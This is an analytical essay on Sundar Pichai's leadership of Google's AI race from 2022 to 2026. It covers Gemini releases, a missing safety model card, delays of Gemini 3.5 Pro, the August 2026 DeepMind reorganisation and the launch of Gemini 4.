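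He was most direct about ChatGPT in October, in a conversation with Salesforce's Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Google already had LaMDA, which one of its engineers had believed to be sentient. Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it a few months later. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him saying that it still had a lot of issues and that people would not have been okay with Google putting it out. City AM reported that he told Benioff Google ran a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, a point he had also made to employees in December 2022.

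Nobody outside Google can check what it would have done if ChatGPT had not come out. Google released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT, and it still had the faults Pichai described, so the product was evidently not much closer to ready. But the public had become more tolerant of those faults. OpenAI had shown that millions of people would use a chatbot that made things up, which made releasing one less risky for Google. Pichai said that he was excited when ChatGPT came out because "the window had shifted", and this fits the facts better than the idea that a launch was already on its way.

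He also compared ChatGPT with YouTube, which appeared while Google was working on video search, and with Instagram, which caught Facebook unprepared. The comparison is less comforting than he made it sound, because Google bought YouTube and Facebook bought Instagram, whereas Google could not buy OpenAI.

In June the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about the previous year's calls for his removal. Pichai replied that he was good at "tuning out noise", and compared the job to diving, where the sea is choppy on top and calm just below. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he concedes that good people outside the company sometimes made good points, but gives no examples. His main defence was that, unlike his critics, he could see how the models were improving and knew that Google was short of computing power while it increased production of its own AI chips. This is plausible,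 but a chief executive can say it in any bad year, and only the results show whether he was right. He also likened running Google to coaching Barcelona or Real Madrid through a bad season, an odd comparison for defending his job because those clubs tend to sack coaches after bad seasons.

Pichai also answered the charge of indecision. He told Fridman that most decisions a leader makes hardly matter, but a few matter a great deal. For those, he said, he listens to everyone, decides, and then asks people who disagree to commit anyway. He thought a leader could do this calmly and still be very firm, which was a claim, in Horowitz's terms, to a wartime leader's firmness without the temper.

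Pichai came closest to answering Thompson's complaint about Google's culture in the *All-In* interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that Google had allowed more free speech than other companies, so outsiders could mistake the voices of perhaps 500 employees for the company's. But he accepted that at Google and across the industry "some of the other things became more of the focus than the mission", and said he had spent several years correcting this. The February 2024 memo contained no such admission. Friedberg also asked whether Google faced the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful company holds back a new product because it would hurt the old one. Pichai answered that "the dilemma only exists if you treat it as a dilemma". His example was YouTube's short videos, which earned far less than long ones when Google introduced them to compete with TikTok.

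After Gemini 3, Pichai gave Kilpatrick a full account of Google's AI effort. *Exploring the wild progress and future of AI at Google* (Payne, 2025) quotes him on the "full stack bet" of 2016, meaning investment in chips, data centres, research and products at the same time. In a transcript published by Wallstreetcn, *How did Google achieve "AI counterattack"?* (2025), he says that Google didn't have enough capacity when demand for generative AI arrived and had to build it, so the company looked slow or behind from outside while it laid the groundwork.

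The dates support part of this account. Google announced its first AI chip in May 2016, and Pichai merged the laboratories ten months before the first serious calls for him to step down. But the account doesn't explain why a company that had bet on AI in 2016 was short of capacity for it in 2023. It also doesn't cover the failures of 2024, which came from poor testing and had little to do with a shortage of chips.

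### Competing explanations

Pichai most often attributed the recovery to Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google trains Gemini on them and uses them, along with Nvidia's chips, to answer users' questions. He told Friedberg that the cost of answering a given query had fallen dramatically in eighteen months, and that this let Google sell good models cheaply. Some outside evidence supports the importance of computing power. Artificial Analysis thought Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors, judging by how much factual knowledge it had, and a company with its own chips can better afford to train and run a very large model. However, Google already had several generations of TPUs in 2022 and still lost its lead, so something else must explain why the recovery came when it did.

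Many observers credited Hassabis with the recovery. One technology entrepreneur told Kahn and colleagues that the contest was in some ways "Demis vs. Sam". The improvements in Gemini 3 do point to the laboratory he ran. Google attributed them both to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data, and to the later stages that shape its behaviour. The gains from pre-training surprised people in the industry who believed it had little more to give, and there were rumours that OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had disappointed. In February 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Hassabis's view that Google could no longer be seen as a sleeping giant.

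Pichai deserves some of the credit given to Hassabis, since he had put Hassabis in charge. Pichai told Fridman that the merger was like combining the departments of Stanford and MIT, and that it took a while because Google Brain ran many projects from the bottom up while DeepMind had one strong vision. Because the merger took time, the critics of 2024 could not have known how well the new laboratory would work by 2025. It was less than a year old when they judged it, and its first Gemini models had roughly matched OpenAI's on benchmarks.

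Brin's contribution is harder to measure. Pichai said Brin sat with the Gemini engineers, writing code and studying graphs of training progress, and that having a founder there gave the team unparalleled energy. Kahn and colleagues mention reports that Brin also pressed staff to work longer hours. He could demand things of employees that a hired chief executive might not, and his presence was a sign that the founders cared about the result. But he had been back since 2023, through both the bad year and the good one, and nobody has shown which decisions would have gone differently without him.

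Google's distribution explains the growth of the Gemini app much better than it explains the quality of the models. Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, and it put Gemini 3 into its search engine on launch day. Ajay Agrawal, who studies the economics of AI, told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything they already used. This reach could not raise Gemini's position on LMArena, where voters do not know whose model they are judging. Google also had billions of users in 2023, when Bard did poorly. Its reach seems to have become valuable once the models were good enough for people to keep using them. Benioff, who said in November that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years, gave it up after two hours with Gemini 3, according to Smith (2025) in *'I'm not going back'*.

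The most likely explanation combines these. The chips and data centres made large models affordable, the merged laboratory learned to use them, and Google's products brought the results to a great many people. Pichai deserves a good share of the credit because he was responsible for the merger and much of the investment. By the same reasoning, he is also responsible for leaving the two laboratories separate until ChatGPT forced Google to merge them.

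### The missing model card

The faster pace had a drawback, which appeared with the year's first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three sets of promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety tests. It accepted a similar code from the G7 countries that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also include explaining what part outsiders such as governments play in assessing risks.

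Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Google had also called Bard experimental two years earlier. The label is hard to take seriously because anyone could use the model and Google was advertising it as the best in the world.

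Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, which one expert on AI governance called "meager". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, reports in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that the card did not mention outside testing until Google revised it on 28 April, and that the revision did not name the testers. A longer report followed in June.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including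 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it told Time magazine that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March.

Whether Google broke its promises depends on how one reads them. The White House pledge requires a report but sets no deadline, so a late report may satisfy its wording. That is a weak defence, because people need a safety report most when a model is new, and a check by the institute after the release could not have informed the decision to release. Google had also promised in Seoul to explain the role of outsiders, but it took five months to give a clear answer to a simple question about it.

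Other companies were doing much the same. OpenAI published its report on a research tool weeks after releasing the tool and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, and Meta's report on Llama 4 was also thin. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first was lowering standards across the industry, and that nobody would sell a car or a plane and look into its safety later. There is no evidence that the missing card led to any harm, or that Pichai's instruction to move faster caused the delay, but safety documentation did fall behind the pace he had set. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, it published the model card the same day.

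## The delayed Gemini model and the renewed doubts of 2026

Within a month, Google lost the lead it had won with Gemini 3, and it fell further behind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a powerful new model. At a meeting in April, Brin urged hundreds of employees to help Google DeepMind move faster, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Business Times. Pichai had also pressed staff to move faster in December 2024, but at that time he thought Google had good models and too few people using them, whereas by 2026 the Gemini app had plenty of users and the problem was the models.

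### A model promised for June

In May, Pichai told Google's annual developer conference that its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model missed that date and another in mid-July. On 16 July Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the model was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. It was only about two weeks past the June date Pichai had announced, so the delay of months was presumably measured against an internal schedule. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% on the news, according to Outlook Business' *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro release over coding issues*.

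The main weakness was agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes and tests software over many steps with little human help. eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* reported that Google refreshed the model's training data in late June and was disappointed by the results. Since 2023 Pichai had argued that a good product matters more than an early one, and by that standard Google was right to hold back a model that did badly in its own tests. But he had named the date himself only a month ahead, so either he did not know how the model was doing or he expected it to improve faster than it did.

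Employees traced the weakness to choices Google made in 2025. One who had worked on training models told Axios that the company did not prioritize agentic coding while it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). An engineer similarly told Nolan that Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were building coding agents, and they later used the same technology in products for people who do not write software.

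These sources are few and anonymous, but a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding, and the timing fits their account. Pichai's biggest task for 2025 had been to win consumers for the Gemini app, and Google did so. If the engineers are right, the company moved quickly enough that year but focused on too narrow a goal. Horowitz's advice that a wartime chief executive should have a single goal is less useful when nobody knows which goal will matter a year later.

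Google also lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper in one week in June. Shazeer, who had returned to the company and become a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher departures raise doubts* (2026) described Jumper's departure as the greater worry, because he did not seem to be driven mainly by money and had probably judged the science to be better elsewhere. Google told Axios that it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Those figures are a fair answer to talk of an exodus, but they don't measure the effect of losing a leader of the laboratory's main project to a competitor.

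The pressure to catch up was also wearing people out. One engineer told Nolan that he or she had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time, and that people burn out when managers tell them it is always crunch time. This is a practical objection to the faster pace that Pichai's critics had urged since 2023, as Google had already been telling its AI staff to hurry for more than three years.

Other employees wanted more restraint. In April Google signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider it, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the agreement in June. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had signed similar agreements. Anthropic would not drop its limits on such uses, and the Pentagon told the military to stop buying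 from it. Anthropic still had better models than Google, so Google can hardly have needed the contract to keep up.

### The call of 22 July

Investment analysts could put their doubts to Pichai directly on 22 July, when Alphabet reported its second-quarter results. Revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion, above the roughly $117 billion analysts had expected, according to *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom* (Ortutay, 2026). In his prepared remarks, published as *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that revenue had grown 17% in search and 82% in cloud computing. Analysts had expected 64% for cloud, according to *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Profit quadrupled from a year earlier to $112.1 billion. A profit nearly as large as revenue cannot have come mainly from selling advertisements and computing,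 so it is a poor guide to how the business was doing.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley began by asking whether Pichai's view of the returns on AI had changed in a year. Pichai said he had become more optimistic and that most companies had barely started using AI.

Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan then asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models, and how Google would close the gap in coding. Pichai replied that the frontier moved fast and that there were "many attributes on which we are still at the frontier". He named coding and agentic coding as areas where Google had to improve. As evidence of progress, he cited Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model released the day before, which scored over ten points higher than its predecessor on a coding test. He said the next generation would need much larger base models, and that Google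 was already training one, Gemini 4, which it would need to compete at that level.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, called Pichai's admission about coding unusually candid. It was consistent with Pichai's earlier concessions about Bard and the Gemini app. His remark about Gemini 4 was more revealing, because if Google needed a larger model to compete at the next frontier, 3.5 Pro was unlikely to restore its lead for long. Pichai said in his prepared remarks that 3.5 Pro was in testing, but he did not tell Anmuth why it was late.

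Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how Google divided its TPUs between its own use and outside customers. Pichai said the first priority was what Google needed to develop frontier models. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein, who in 2024 had wondered whether Google had the right management, asked a similar question about computing power in general. Pichai gave much the same answer, placing search, YouTube and cloud customers after model development.

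Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models faster, and whether the Flash series put it in the crowded, cheap end of the market. Pichai said Google wanted the best model at every price and planned to release models almost monthly while it built Gemini 4, which would be the basis for further rapid releases. Google kept to the near-monthly pace, releasing four Flash models in 106 days by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). But these models did little for its standing. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro.

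Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked what advantage Google would have if every company's models became equally good. Pichai answered that customers buy whole systems, for example to defend their networks, and that the model is "just an ingredient". Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, later supported this view, telling Nolan that having the best model was nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it because it also had its own chips, cloud business and applications. If so, falling behind in models did not threaten Google's existence, and the company was not at war in Horowitz's sense.

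The cloud figures support Pichai's answer to Nathanson better than they support his answer to Anmuth. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) attributed much of the strength of Google's AI platform for businesses to other companies' models, such as Claude. They also estimated that sales of TPU systems to outside customers had added about $1.2 billion to the quarter's cloud revenue. Pichai had cited developers' use of Google's own models as a sign of momentum, because it had risen in three months from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Kan and colleagues pointed out that this was growth of 38%, down from 60% the quarter before.

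Alphabet's shares dipped after the results. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) attributed the dip to the company's finances rather than its AI models. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for its investments, had turned negative, and Google had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $15 billion, to a range of $195 billion to $205 billion. These figures gave investors who had once worried that Pichai was doing too little about AI reason to ask whether he was overspending.

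### The August reorganisation

Two weeks after the call, on 5 August, Pichai changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

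Jeff Dean left the same day after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. He took with him Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him. Alphabet invested in the new company and agreed to supply its computing power, so the parting was friendly. Alphabet's shares still fell about 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

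Pichai and Hassabis (2026) wrote Google's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In a public post quoted in ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), Pichai described Hassabis as "stepping up" and said he would have time to shape scientific discovery and the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Hassabis said that AGI was close and that he wanted to concentrate on the big picture. Pichai also told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete. Google's computing power and distribution were hard to dispute, but the claim about talent was easier to question because four of the company's best-known researchers left that day.

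Reuters spoke to seven people who knew about Gemini's development and concluded in The Business Times that the changes were part of an effort to regain the lead. Google told staff on 6 August that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into the main company. On this reading, Pichai was shortening the chain of command. Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, controls the research, the models and the Gemini app, and reports directly to Pichai.

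Employees in London were less sure that there was a plan. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to poor performance with a huge reorganisation. Others saw the loss of DeepMind's chief executive as one more step in its absorption by the parent company. Google denied that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research. Some staff had also found Hassabis remote, especially compared with Brin, though Google disputed that too. Many observers had credited Hassabis with the success of 2025, so they have some reason to hold him, along with Pichai, responsible for the delays of 2026.

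The harshest criticism came from Kan and colleagues, who wrote two days after the announcement that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its chance of producing the best model again had dropped to zero. They blamed a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture, which they said new leaders would not change. Their main evidence was that Google was selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. They reasoned that a company determined to have the best model would keep those chips for its own researchers. Pichai had told Sheridan that model development came first, which would be consistent with the sale if DeepMind already had all the chips it could use. But Google was telling investors at the same time that it was short of capacity.

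They also considered the opposing argument that the old arrangement was not working and that Google could start afresh with a new team, perhaps after buying a smaller laboratory. They dismissed it because Google had bought DeepMind that way twelve years earlier and was still behind. That is a weak reason to rule out a recovery, since DeepMind had produced what they called arguably the best model in the world only nine months before.

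### Protecting search or damaging it

Critics in 2026 also disagreed about what Pichai had done to Google's search engine. Dias (2026), in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, argued that Google has the data, chips and distribution to win in AI, but that its incentives may keep it protecting search instead of disrupting it. He compared Google with Microsoft, which once had similar advantages. Thompson had made the same comparison in 2024, but he was describing a culture. Dias's argument would apply to a company with any culture, because a business that earns most of its money from one product has good reasons to favour that product in each decision, even if those decisions are a mistake overall.

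Sharan, a former energy executive at General Electric, made the opposite complaint in *How Sam Altman fooled Sundar Pichai* (2026). He argued that Altman had persuaded the market to see an error-prone pattern-matching system as a thinking mind, and that Pichai panicked. He said that by putting AI summaries at the top of search results, Google was paying to teach the public not to click on links, even though its income depends on those clicks. Sharan thought Google was now trapped, because its advertising business would suffer if it carried on with AI and investors would punish it if it turned back. He did not ask for Pichai's removal.

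Sharan's two main claims do not fit together well. If the summaries were as unreliable as he says, people would have to check them and would keep clicking on links. His claim that AI has no paying market also looked out of date two months later, when Google reported its cloud growth. His point about advertising is stronger, because it requires only that people find the summaries good enough, but search revenue was still growing at 17% in the second quarter.

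The DeepMind engineers' comments about coding fit Dias's argument. They described a company that put its effort into defending search and chat while its competitors developed something new. But Google also rebuilt search around AI at some risk to its income, the policy Sharan attacked, whereas a company caught in the innovator's dilemma is supposed to protect its existing product by leaving it alone. Pichai seems to have taken risks with search but been slow to see that a different product would matter as much.

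### Gemini 4

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon instead, ten months after Gemini 3. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that, by Google's own figures, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests of coding and office work. At first only Google's staff and a group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it. Google also put the model through the American government's voluntary pre-release checks and said paying subscribers would get access after more testing.

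Some of the staff who tried Argon were unimpressed. Oreskovic (2026), in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*, relayed comments from Bloomberg's sources, who said the model did well on tests but disappointed in real work, particularly in designing user interfaces. They also worried that such a large model would be expensive to run. Two of them suspected "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model for test scores even if that makes it less useful. Google said it was inaccurate that the model underperformed at coding, and Tulsee Doshi told Mills that many employees relied on it for their hardest problems. Both accounts may be honest, because a model can be excellent at one kind of programming and poor at another, but few people outside Google could test it for themselves.

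Mills suggested that the long wait might count in Google's favour, since OpenAI had just scrapped a model over security problems. The limited release was more careful than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had opened to everyone without a model card. But Google delayed 3.5 Pro because it was not good enough at coding, and nobody reported that safety was a reason.

If Argon is as good as Google's figures suggest, Kan and colleagues were wrong to rule out a recovery. The August reorganisation would deserve little of the credit, because Google had started training Gemini 4 before 22 July, while Hassabis still ran the laboratory.
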